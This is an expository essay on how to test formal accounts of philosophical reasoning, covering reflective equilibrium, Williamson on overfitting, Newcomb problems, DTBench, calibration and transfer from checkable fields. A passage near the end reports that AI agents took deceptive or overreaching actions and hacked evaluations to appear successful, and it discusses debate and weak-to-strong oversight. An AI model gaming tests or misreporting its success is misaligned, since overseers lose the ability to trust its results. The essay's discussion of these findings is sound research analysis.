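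Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the method's success depends mostly on starting with good judgments. They imagined someone, one of whose considered judgments is that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If he works carefully toward a consistent set of views around this conviction, he may follow the method perfectly and still end up with a monstrous morality. The formal model can also depend heavily on its starting point. For the versions that use x in place of x² in the penalties, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* proves that if faithfulness has more weight than account, the best state keeps every starting commitment.

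Beisbart and colleagues reply to the charge that the method is too conservative by saying that this depends on the weights. A low weight on faithfulness lets people abandon more of what they started with, but it also makes it easier to abandon the good judgments. In the four-sentence run, it led the person to give up Switch, and philosophers disagree about whether this was an improvement. Another reply is to restrict the starting points, as Rawls did with his conditions on competent judges. That would exclude anyone who hadn't tried to allow for his own biases, but a calm, well-informed person could still begin with a bad conviction.

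In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett attacked Goodman's claim that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and the inferences are justified if they fit the rules. They gave the example that many people think black is due after a long run of reds at roulette. These people accept the inference in particular cases, and they also accept the general rule when somebody states it. Their judgments and their principle agree, but the principle is a fallacy because earlier spins don't affect later ones.

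The gambler gets a perfect score in the formal model. Suppose the pool contains his rule and three verdicts about particular evenings that follow from it, and he starts with the three verdicts. With the weights from the trolley example, the program picks the rule as his theory and he accepts it. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are then all 1, and his Z is 1, compared with 0.994 in the trolley case.

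L. Jonathan Cohen defended Goodman's approach in 1981 by arguing that people who make such errors already have the right standards in their intuitions but fail to apply them, as a native speaker can make a mistake in grammar. On this view, the gambler would give up his rule if he thought about it longer or studied the records of enough spins. Perhaps he would, but some gamblers keep such a rule all their lives. Stich and Nisbett preferred to use the equilibrium reached by the experts whom a person regards as authorities, so the tester must again decide whom to trust.

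The most common reply is to widen the equilibrium. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person's principles and judgments must also fit background theories, such as scientific theories or theories of what a person is. The formal model can represent this by counting an argument as valid if it is valid given those theories. If the gambler's background theory is that each spin is independent of earlier ones, his rule and all three verdicts are false given that theory. The program then makes him reject everything he started with, with a Z of 0.944. Keeping one of the verdicts would give a slightly lower score, 0.941. If the weight on faithfulness is raised from 0.10 to 0.12 and the weight on systematicity is lowered by the same amount, he keeps that verdict.

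The cure works because the modeller supplied the right background theory. If the gambler's background theory were that wheels tend to balance themselves out, he would be as stable in a wide equilibrium as he was before. To avoid this problem, Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version in the 1970s, required background theories to have support that doesn't come from the same judgments the principles are supposed to explain. Probability theory meets this condition in the gambler's case, because people can check it against dice, insurance claims and the casino's accounts without relying on his hunches about roulette. A theory of personhood used to decide between rival principles about killing is much less likely to meet it, because people often choose such a theory partly for its moral consequences.

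## Success on new puzzles

An account can fit every judgment its designer knew about because the designer kept adjusting it until it did. In the toy account of lying, "never lie" conflicted with the judgment about the murderer at the door. A designer could change the rule to "never lie, except to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding". But suppose a kidnapper phones to ask whether you have called the police. The new rule forbids you to lie to him, which most people would find absurd. Another rule, "never lie, except to someone who would use the truth to harm an innocent person", lets you lie to him. Both rules match all three original judgments, so the original cases couldn't show which rule was better.

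A puzzle written after the account is finished is a harder test, because the designer can't have shaped the account to fit it. Statisticians do something similar when they hold back some of their data and check a finished model against it. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers doubts that ethicists can copy them, because it isn't clear which cases to hold back, or whether there are enough good ones to do so. Designers also can't forget familiar cases like the trolley problem while building an account, so the tester needs new ones.

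The kidnapper case is easy to score because nearly everyone would give the same verdict. Puzzles that leave people unsure need a different standard of success. If the answer follows from assumptions stated in the puzzle, the tester can check the account's answer against it. Otherwise she can check whether careful people who have never seen the account reach the same answer, or whether the account predicted the answer they would reach after arguing about it. She can also compare its results on old and new cases. If it matches 95% of the verdicts on famous cases but only 60% on new ones, its designer has probably fitted it too closely to the famous ones. The new puzzles may just be harder, but then rival accounts should do worse on them too.

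### Williamson on fitting theories to mistakes

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that his colleagues routinely overfit, complicating good theories to accommodate intuitive verdicts that may be errors.

He takes the idea of overfitting from statistics. Suppose, for example, that *y* is always exactly 2*x*, and a scientist measures *y* four times and makes one mistake, at *x* = 3.

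| *x* | True value | Measured | Best straight line, *y* = 2.1*x* | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | none | 12.6 | −8 |

The cubic curve passes through every measurement but is far off at *x* = 6, where the line is close to the truth despite missing every measurement. The line's largest miss is at *x* = 3, which gives the scientist a reason to check that measurement. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft of the book's second chapter, explains that a curve with as many adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, as there are data points can pass through all of them, including any that are wrong. With too many degrees of freedom, errors in the data don't stand out.

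Williamson treats a verdict on a thought experiment as an attempt to measure whether something is true. Most such measurements may be right, but a large set of them probably contains a mistake. If a theory of knowledge has to fit 60 verdicts, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is under 5%. He imagines scientists who permanently discard a theory at the first report of a contrary observation. They would eventually discard a true theory because of a faulty report. He thinks many philosophers treat counterexamples in much the same way.

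Williamson thinks many of the errors come from heuristics, quick ways of answering a question that usually work. His *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* describes the heuristic of ignoring small differences. It makes it seem undeniable that removing one hair from a man who isn't bald won't make him bald. But by applying this claim repeatedly, you can prove that a man with no hair isn't bald. To avoid a sharp boundary between bald and not bald, some philosophers replace classical logic with something more complicated. Williamson keeps classical logic and rejects the claim about one hair. He therefore accepts that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, though nobody can know which number.

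He doesn't defend every simple theory in this way. After Gettier, philosophers added condition after condition to the definition of knowledge, and each new version met new counterexamples. Williamson considers this a classic case of overfitting, but he also rejects the original definition, justified true belief. To save it by blaming a heuristic for the verdicts on Gettier's cases, he says, someone would have to:

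- specify the heuristic;
- find independent evidence that people use it;
- show that it produces these verdicts;
- explain why the word "know" would still refer to justified true belief when people don't use it that way.

He knows of no promising attempt to do any of this, and he conjectures that no correct definition of the kind philosophers wanted exists.

Making a theory more flexible can also make it predict less. The philosopher Daniel Greco, who reviewed the book, gives an example in *Biting Bullets*. Somebody rolls a die behind a screen and tells you that the number is prime. The standard model of belief starts with six possibilities, rules out 1, 4 and 6, and gives a probability of one third to each of 2, 3 and 5. You can then work out which bets you should accept. But some people are unsure which numbers are prime, and the standard model can't represent them. You could instead use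 twelve possibilities, two for each number, one where it is prime and one where it isn't. This larger model can represent any mistake about primes, but it no longer implies what a person will believe about the die after learning that the number is prime, so you have to specify that separately. Designers of an account of philosophical reasoning face the same choice, because philosophers haven't worked out all the consequences of what they believe either.

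### Replies to Williamson

Some critics deny that verdicts shared by nearly everyone can be errors of this kind. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025), one reader argued that mistakes in using language show up as departures from what competent speakers do, so a theory of a word's meaning should explain their shared use of it, not dismiss it. The reader was less sure that this applies to metaphysics, where judges with no stake in the theory are harder to find. Another reader pointed out that a philosopher may also withhold judgment. A geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but knows of no alternative geometry needn't accept Euclid's system just because it is the simplest available. A formal account would need the same option, so a tester should let it answer "undecided".

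Kit Fine, one of the philosophers Williamson accuses of overfitting, disputes how Williamson counts degrees of freedom. Fine's theory of meaning gives each sentence two sets of states, those that would make it true and those that would make it false. Williamson objects that the second set is an extra adjustable part. If a teacher tells you exactly what would make a foreign sentence true, you don't think she has left out half its meaning.

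Fine replies in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* that the second set needn't be adjustable. He argues that what makes a simple sentence false is fixed by facts about which states exclude which others, such as the fact that a patch's being red excludes its being green. These facts are constants like the speed of light, so nobody can vary them to suit the data. Williamson answers that stone-age people didn't know the speed of light, and that theorists who don't know a constant's value can still vary their guesses about it.

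This dispute bears on the weights in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, which determine how much a close fit matters relative to economy. Even if there is one correct set of weights, a designer who tries different values until the verdicts look right is still fitting the model to the data.

Modern AI models seem to be a counterexample to the argument, because they have enormous numbers of adjustable parameters and still predict new data well. According to Greco, Williamson's answer is roughly that philosophers mostly want understanding, which a black box with trillions of parameters doesn't give. If so, an account with many adjustable parts could pass a test on new puzzles, but passing wouldn't show that it explained anything.

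Williamson's advice also assumes that philosophy is much like the sciences. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post on LessWrong, sets out his view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. The post infers that if he is right and we can build AIs that automate the sciences, we can build AIs that automate philosophy too. However, it judges Wei Dai, who doubts that the methods are so similar, more likely to be right. One commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people have had so much more success in formalising the others. Another thought philosophy is distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, because they get no feedback from reality.

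A tester who writes a new puzzle usually gets another human verdict, and the heuristic that distorted the old verdicts may distort this one too. Powers notes that someone who forecast clouds can look at the sky, whereas it is much less obvious when one should divert a trolley. If Williamson is right about baldness, an account that includes the rule "one tiny difference never matters" would agree with people about heaps, tall men and any number of new examples while being wrong about all of them.

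### One Newcomb problem, worked through

Decision theory has some new puzzles whose answers a tester can mark. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a class of problems, named after Newcomb's, in which your action gives evidence about things it doesn't cause. In one version of Newcomb's own problem, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains $1 million or nothing, depending on a prediction of your choice. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

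*Evidential decision theory* tells you to estimate how well things would go given that you had made each choice, counting the choice as evidence:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

So it recommends one box.

*Causal decision theory* counts only what your choice brings about, and your choice can't change what is already in the box. If *q* is your probability that the million is there, the values are:

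- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so this theory recommends both.

Many people know that evidential theorists take one box and causal theorists take two. A new version of the problem can show whether someone understands why. Suppose the open box contains $990,000 instead of $1,000, and the predictor is 90% accurate. Evidential decision theory still values taking one box at $900,000, but it now values taking both at $100,000 + $990,000 = $1,090,000, so it recommends taking both. With this predictor, it recommends both boxes whenever the open box contains more than $800,000.

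In another version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box on seeing the money there. You look and see the million. Causal decision theory again recommends both boxes. Evidential decision theory does too, provided the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, because you already know the million is there and your choice gives you no evidence about it.

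Anyone who knows the definitions can check these answers, but the definitions don't show which theory is right about the original problem. If a thousand people played it, the one-boxers would win about $900,000 each on average and the two-boxers about $101,000. One commenter on the LessWrong post described a person who admitted this and still argued for taking both boxes. Another replied that the result is practically part of the problem's statement, so anyone surprised that two-boxers accept it has probably misunderstood them. Two-boxers think that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly and that each one-boxer still gave up $1,000, so playing the game more times wouldn't settle the disagreement.

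### What a 98% score on DTBench shows

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) separates these two kinds of question, though it tests language models rather than formal accounts. A team at Redwood Research built it from 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about faithful predictions of a model's behaviour or a model's dealings with exact or near copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions from scratch.

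The 407 "capability" questions have determinate answers, all of which Emery Cooper checked independently. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Epoch AI records how often each model's attitudes match evidential decision theory.

Random guessing on the capability questions would score 40%, so someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70%. Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. The best possible score is probably close to 100%, so the test has little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

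A score of 98% on the capability questions is good evidence that the model can work out what follows from an unfamiliar description of predictors and copies. Most of the questions were original, so the model had to do more than repeat what textbooks say about Newcomb, though leakage becomes more likely once a test has circulated for a while. The score is not evidence that the model's own view of Newcomb's problem is correct, because a model that always recommended one box and a model that always recommended both could each get that score.

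These questions would be too easy for a formal account in one way, because a program that implements causal decision theory gives that theory's recommendations by construction. They would be too hard in another, because somebody has to translate each story about boxes and predictors into probabilities and causes for the program, and that may be most of the work. DTBench is more useful as a model for part of a test. It shows that a tester can ask new questions about philosophical problems and still have an answer key, as long as she asks what follows from a theory and not whether the theory is true.

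### Puzzles written after the account is finished

When a puzzle has no determinate answer, the tester can at least prevent the designer from adapting the account to it. The designer first gives a third party the complete definition, including every weight. People who haven't seen the account then write the puzzles, and other people who haven't seen it translate them into its formal language. If the designer changes the definition afterwards, the result counts as a new account and needs new puzzles.

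Paleka and colleagues did something like this for language models by asking them to forecast events that happened after their training data ended. DTBench comes fairly close for philosophy, because its questions were mostly original. But a model counts as frozen in the required sense only if its developers finished training it before the questions existed.

### Puzzles on which rival accounts disagree

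A puzzle can't show which of two accounts is better if both give the same answer. If they agree on 90% of puzzles, a tester who picks puzzles at random would need about 200 to find 20 that distinguish them. But formal accounts compute their answers, so she can run both on thousands of generated puzzles and keep only those on which they differ. For evidential and causal decision theory, she doesn't need to search, because they disagree on every Newcomb problem with the 90% predictor and less than $800,000 in the open box.

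Philosophers have long used Newcomb's problem in this way, but they still disagree about it, so a puzzle that divides the theories may also divide the judges. Powers notes that moral theories agree on easy cases such as promise-breaking and disagree about harming one person to save many, which is the disagreement ethicists want to resolve. Counting the theories on each side wouldn't resolve it.

The best puzzles are therefore ones on which the accounts disagree but people, answering separately, mostly agree. The kidnapper's phone call is one, because the two repaired rules about lying give different answers to it and few people would hesitate over the answer. If Williamson is right, though, people sometimes agree because they share a heuristic. The tester should throw out any puzzle where she has reason to suspect this, before she sees which account it favours.

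### Predicting what experts will conclude

An account can also predict how experts' opinions will change. The tester takes a new puzzle, asks a panel of experts for their first verdicts, and gives the account the same information. She records its prediction of their later verdicts and keeps it secret from the experts, because it might influence them. Then the experts debate for perhaps a month and vote again.

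Suppose 60 of 100 experts first answer "yes", the account predicts that 45 will do so after the debate, and 48 do. The account is off by 3, and the trivial forecast that nobody will change their mind is off by 12. On many questions the trivial forecast will be hard to beat, because philosophers' views changed so little between the two surveys. The tester should also collect forecasts from people who know the panel well, since someone who understands their colleagues might predict the vote without being good at philosophy.

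Researchers have already tried parts of this design. The people who predicted the results of the 2009 survey were forecasting expert opinion, but there was no debate whose outcome they could predict. Cooper and colleagues recorded their raters' scores before and after discussion, but they did so to measure agreement, not to test forecasts of it.

An account could also predict which argument will change people's minds. The tester would show that argument to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare the two halves' views. This would test whether the account can propose good arguments as well as evaluate them, and success would be impressive if nobody on the panel had already thought of the argument. Success would mainly be evidence of descriptive correctness. Manipulative arguments can also change minds, so it would be evidence of normative correctness only if debate tends to improve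 experts' views.

### Who is at fault when a prediction fails

If the account and the experts disagree about a new puzzle, one of them is wrong, and someone may also have translated the puzzle badly. The less reliable the experts are on such puzzles, the less the disagreement counts against the account. Suppose the tester starts out 50% confident that the account is correct. A correct account would get a yes-or-no puzzle right 95% of the time, allowing for bad translations, and an incorrect one would get it right half the time. If the experts' majority is right on 80% of such puzzles, one disagreement lowers her confidence to 32%. If it is right on 60%, her confidence falls to 45%, and if it is right on 50%, her confidence stays at 50%.

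Sometimes the experts, or everyone, are wrong. Powers uses an example from Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. That principle condemns the unequal marriages of his day, but most people around him thought such marriages were fine, and Kant himself asserted the husband's superiority. Powers regards that assertion, seen as part of a moral model, as an ad hoc addition that makes the principle fit what people then believed. With this addition, the model also implies that unequal pay and unequal treatment in public life are acceptable. The original principle was right, even though it didn't match the verdicts of its time.

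A designer who says the experts got a puzzle wrong should have to support that claim. Williamson's demands on anyone who wants to rescue the justified true belief account of knowledge work well here. The designer has to name the heuristic that misled the experts, find independent evidence that people use it, and show that it leads to the experts' verdict. The tester can then check what else the explanation predicts. If the heuristic is to ignore small differences, for example, people should also ignore them outside philosophy, such as when they judge whether a slowly changing picture has changed. The tester can also reword the puzzle and see whether the experts still give the same verdict.

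If the designer changes the account instead, the change may fix only the puzzle that prompted it or also cover similar ones. Adding "or to a kidnapper who asks about the police" to the first rule about lying makes it fit again, but the rule still gives the wrong answer about a stalker who asks for his former wife's address. Replacing it with the rule about people who would use the truth to harm the innocent covers both cases. The new rule then needs testing on puzzles that its designer hasn't seen, which no longer include the stalker case.

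## Testing the method where answers can be checked

When an account and a panel of experts disagree about a new philosophical puzzle, the tester often can't tell which is wrong. In arithmetic she could work out the answer, and in weather forecasting she could wait until tomorrow. So she might run the same method on mathematics, science or forecasting, count its mistakes, and use the score to decide how far to trust it on philosophy. Transfer means carrying confidence from questions whose answers people can check to those they can't. Scoring the method is easy, but it is hard to decide how much a good record in arithmetic should raise her confidence about ethics.

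### Pointing the telescope at something known

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Robert Cummins (1998) considers reflective equilibrium to be ordinary scientific method under a new name, since scientists also adjust theories to data and sometimes data to theories. But scientists can check the instruments that supply their data. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* recounts Cummins's example of Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at things whose size, shape, distance and colour people already knew, and seeing what distortions it introduced.

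Cummins thinks that nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions, the verdicts people give on cases like Gettier's. A tester would need a list of correct verdicts. She can't get it from intuition, which is what she is testing, or from experts' intuitions, because nobody has calibrated those either. Testing only on cases where everyone already agrees would be pointless. The only remaining source is a complete theory of the subject, such as a theory of knowledge, supported by its simplicity and fruitfulness. But anyone who had this theory could use it to answer every question about knowledge, so philosophers could calibrate their intuitions only once they no longer needed them.

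Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye specialist asks you to read a chart and compares your answers with what he sees on it. Somebody could check his eyes too, but only with another pair. Galileo's critics also knew the size and colour of earthly things by looking at them. If people can calibrate eyesight at all, they do it with other eyesight, so Cummins's conditions are too strict.

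In 2012 Jonathan Weinberg and several colleagues proposed a weaker standard, which they called extrapolative calibration. The tester needs a part of the subject where she can check the instrument, and a theory of the instrument that explains why it should work in the rest. Galileo could check his telescope against towers but not against lunar craters, and opponents such as Martin Horky used this against him. To trust it on craters, he needed a reason to think that a telescope treats light from both in the same way. Similarly, if a formal account does well in arithmetic, the tester still needs a reason to think it will work in philosophy.

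Weinberg and his colleagues thought that philosophers had no counterpart to the optics, but Irikefe thinks they have one. On his view, people judge whether the man in Gettier's story knows something with the same ability they use to judge whether a colleague knows about a meeting. He limits the claim to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, such as Russell's stopped clock. This excludes a story in which rays from outer space cause a brain lesion that reliably produces true beliefs. He cites a study covering 23 countries and 17 languages, in which between roughly 70% and 90% of people agreed with most philosophers that someone in a Gettier case lacks knowledge.

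Agreement across cultures is good evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on culture, but weaker evidence that it is right. If every ruler in the world were an inch short, people everywhere would report the same wrong lengths.

Avner Baz, another critic of arguing from cases, thinks that everyday judgments differ from philosophers' judgments about cases because they meet resistance. If you tell a colleague that Ann knows the way and Ann gets lost, your colleague can complain. If you misjudge a Gettier case, you risk only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". Irikefe replies that people can ignore feedback in everyday life too. In a survey of almost 700 American adults, researchers showed photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was clearly smaller, but 15% of his voters picked it, compared with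 3% of people who hadn't voted. This shows that feedback doesn't always correct people, but the researchers could still tell who was wrong, which is all a tester needs from a checkable question.

### Choosing rules of reasoning by their record

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of advanced AI, has suggested an ambitious form of the indirect test, which Bentham's Bulldog described in July 2026:

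1. Train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, or "epistemic constitutions". One might lean heavily on intuitions and another on simplicity. They might also differ over whether to trust verdicts on particular cases more than general principles.
2. Compare their answers to questions that people can check, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
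3. Put philosophical questions to the AIs with the best records, and trust their answers.

Nobody has tried this, and the AIs it requires don't exist. But a tester could do something similar with existing formal accounts. She could give the computer model of reflective equilibrium untrained people's judgments about how objects fall, and find the weights that most often lead it to the correct laws of motion. She would then have a reason to choose those weights that didn't depend on liking the model's moral conclusions.

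Shulman's proposal assumes that the rules which do best on checkable questions also do best on the others. The tester's confidence in this assumption limits what she can learn. Suppose she is comparing two sets of rules, and thinks there is a 40% chance that being better at forecasting guarantees being better at ethics and a 60% chance that it is irrelevant. If one set clearly wins at forecasting, she should be 70% confident that it is better at ethics (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). After a thousand forecasts she may be practically certain which set forecasts better, but a million more would not raise her confidence above 70%, because only evidence about whether forecasting skill carries over to ethics could do that.

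The AIs might also get their good records by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or appear to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some apparently successful runs succeeded by hacking the evaluation. An AI that scored well this way would have shown skill at finding weaknesses in tests, and it would find more of them where nobody can check the answers. A formal account that only computes its verdicts from a fixed definition cannot cheat this way, though its designer might be able to.

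### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan that starts with human graders instead of checkable questions. Philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers modify the AIs until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Graders are supposed to mark the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, though an AI that concluded the Earth is flat would lose marks because its reasoning must have gone badly wrong somewhere.

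For this to work, graders on every rung must be able to recognise philosophy better than their own. It seems plausible that people can, since many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing excellent philosophy, and very few could do it at his level. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this ability might run out at some level, though he would find it surprising if it stopped abruptly. Good reasoning may also lead to more than one moral view. The ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case different ladders would lead to different views. Bentham's Bulldog answers that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may do the same for a moral theory.

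Small failures would add up over several generations. If graders have a 90% chance of rewarding good reasoning in each generation, independently of the others, the chance that they do so for five generations in a row is 59%. The failures might not be independent, though. Graders who rewarded an impressive style would produce AIs with that style, which would probably reward it too when they became graders.

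### Weak judges and strong advisers

To test whether a weaker judge can recognise better answers than it could produce, researchers can use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a strong language model read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. A judge who hadn't read the story then chose between the answers. Weaker language models chose correctly 76% of the time and humans 88% of the time. Without a debate, the figures were 48% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

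The debate itself seems to help judges, not just the experts' advice. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human experts on the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two experts debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

In Khan's experiment, though, the debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Philosophers have no such private text to quote from, because the judge can read Gettier's story as easily as the debaters can. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in 2024. Debate helped weak judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't. The results were mixed when both had the same information and the judge was simply less capable, which is closer to the situation in philosophy.

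Another experiment bears on the step in which a weaker grader trains a stronger student. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its teacher. So a student need not copy its teacher's mistakes. But GPT-4 had probably learned much of what those tasks required before this training, and the weak answers may only have prompted it to use that knowledge. If a student already has mistaken views about ethics, the same training might make it more confident in them.

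All these experiments test language models and their judges, not formal accounts, and the models are now old. The results give the ladder some support over a single rung, on questions with known answers.

### What training on mathematics does for other subjects

Skill at checkable work doesn't seem to transfer completely to uncheckable work. In 2026, METR found that when progress was easy to verify, such as when rewriting an existing program, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that needed strategic judgment. METR based this finding partly on eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

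Cooper and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback. Questions whose answers nobody can verify don't provide that feedback. In an interview for the research organisation Forethought, Wei Dai discussed whether such a lag in philosophy is inevitable. Models' scores on Cooper and colleagues' three-test philosophy index have still risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The improvement could be transfer from mathematics and code, or the result of other changes developers made in those years.

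Controlled experiments can separate these explanations. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied training that rewards a model when a checker confirms its answer. They compared 18 models trained in roughly this way with their earlier versions on 16 tests. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models were trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Results varied a lot, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on.

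They then trained three copies of one small model, giving each 40,000 problems from a different area. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse on a mixture of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. The copy trained on code also got worse on that mixture. The third copy, trained on knowledge-heavy questions like those in the mixture, improved at mathematics but got worse in its own area. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code share a pattern of strict logical steps, while law and medicine have no common pattern to learn. The law and medicine questions still had answer keys, which philosophical questions generally lack, so the experiment is only partial evidence about philosophy.

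Yin, Fu and colleagues came closer to open questions in *Where and What to Reward* (2026). They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got mathematics problems, and a program rewarded correct answers. Another got ordinary conversational requests, and a second model trained on human preferences scored each reply. The table shows each copy's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and how often a language model judge preferred its replies on two tests of open-ended conversation.

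| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, learned preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics helped a great deal with conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. The gap remained even when other researchers trained a model on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers, from many subjects. That model scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the conversation tests. The copy trained on conversation, however, improved nearly as much at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

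Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The untrained model could continue text but had not learned to answer requests, so any training that made it answer properly would have helped. The judge also scored replies by preference rather than truth, and the copy trained on conversation had practice producing the kind of reply that is preferred. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the scores were much lower (8.9% and 21.9% on AlpacaEval 2), but the order was the same.

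These results suggest that transfer is partial, which fits the small effect of extra "thinking" on models' ratings of arguments. But they don't directly test Shulman's assumption that the *ranking* of different rules carries over, which could be true even if every system did worse at philosophy than at mathematics. A tester could try out his plan by treating a subject such as medicine as if nobody could check the answers. She would rank thirty methods by their results in mathematics and physics, pick the best, and only then look up how all thirty had done in medicine. If the method she picked usually did well in medicine and in several other subjects treated the same way, she would have a reason to raise the 40% in the earlier example.

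### Whether philosophy rewards the same habits

Even a perfect test on checkable questions would leave out what may be their most important difference from ethical ones. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reasoning about checkable questions may mostly be a matter of finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas in ethics you may not reach the right view unless you start with the right intuitions. Suppose two AIs reason identically, but one starts with the intuition that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's and the other with the intuition that it hardly matters. They will prove the same theorems and make the same weather forecasts, so we can't use their track records to decide which to trust about eating meat.

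The best rules of reasoning may also differ between subjects because the data differ in quality. Suppose nine verdicts fit a simple rule and a tenth conflicts with it, while a more complicated rule with one exception fits all ten. Before considering the tenth verdict, you think the simple rule is nine times as likely to be correct as the complicated one. If such verdicts are right 99% of the time, as careful measurements might be, the probability of the simple rule falls from 90% to 8%, and you should accept the exception. If they are right only 80% of the time, the simple rule is still 69% likely, and you should treat the tenth verdict as a mistake. A method that always accepts the exception would therefore do well in a laboratory but overfit in ethics. A method that took the reliability of the verdicts into account would suit both subjects, but to apply it to ethics you would have to know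 how reliable moral verdicts are, which Cummins thought nobody could measure.

Bentham's Bulldog has a general reply to doubts about transfer. People evolved a broad ability to reason, along with some intuitions, because these helped them survive and reproduce, not because they helped anyone get Newcomb's problem right. People then used these faculties to discover, for example, that logical positivism is false. If general faculties were enough for that, an AI with better ones should be able to go further. One objection is that people have special access to moral truths because these depend on human attitudes. He replies that whether God exists and whether time really passes don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so people who know anything about those subjects must have learned it in some other way. He also expects superintelligent AIs to lack some common human biases, such as neglecting the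 scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

This reply assumes that people know some philosophy, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. For everyone else, its force depends on which philosophical questions people have settled. The settled results are mostly refutations, like the cases against justified true belief and against Ayer's formula for meaningful statements. Mathematicians also find counterexamples and show that definitions exclude nothing, so one would expect that skill to transfer. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, however, halfers and thirders agree on all the arithmetic, and each side includes people who are excellent at probability, so skill at probability hasn't been enough to settle the dispute. A good record in mathematics should therefore raise a tester's trust in an account's objections to other people's theories more than her trust in its answer to a question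 like Sleeping Beauty.

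## Combining the tests: independent evidence and shared errors

No single test described so far can establish that a formal account is right. Running several helps if a wrong account passed one by luck, because it will probably fail the next. It helps less if the account passed because it shares a mistake with the people who wrote the answers, since it will then tend to pass every test those people mark.

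### Four passed tests

Suppose an account passes four tests. It reproduces accepted resolutions, agrees with experts' verdicts, agrees with their ratings of arguments, and gives the answers that careful people give to new puzzles. The numbers that follow are invented. The tester starts 10% confident that the account is normatively correct. She thinks a correct account would pass each test 90% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

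The calculation is easiest in odds. A confidence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each pass multiplies the odds by 3 if the tests are independent. The tests are independent if, once you know whether an account is correct, knowing its result on one test doesn't help you predict its results on the others.

> 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a confidence of 90%.

Now suppose that all four tests rest on the same philosophers' intuitions. A fifth of incorrect accounts copy those intuitions faithfully, mistakes included, and so pass each test 90% of the time, just as a correct account does. The other four fifths pass each test 15% of the time. An incorrect account still passes any single test 30% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), so each test on its own is as strong as before. But the chance that an incorrect account passes all four is now

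> 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.13

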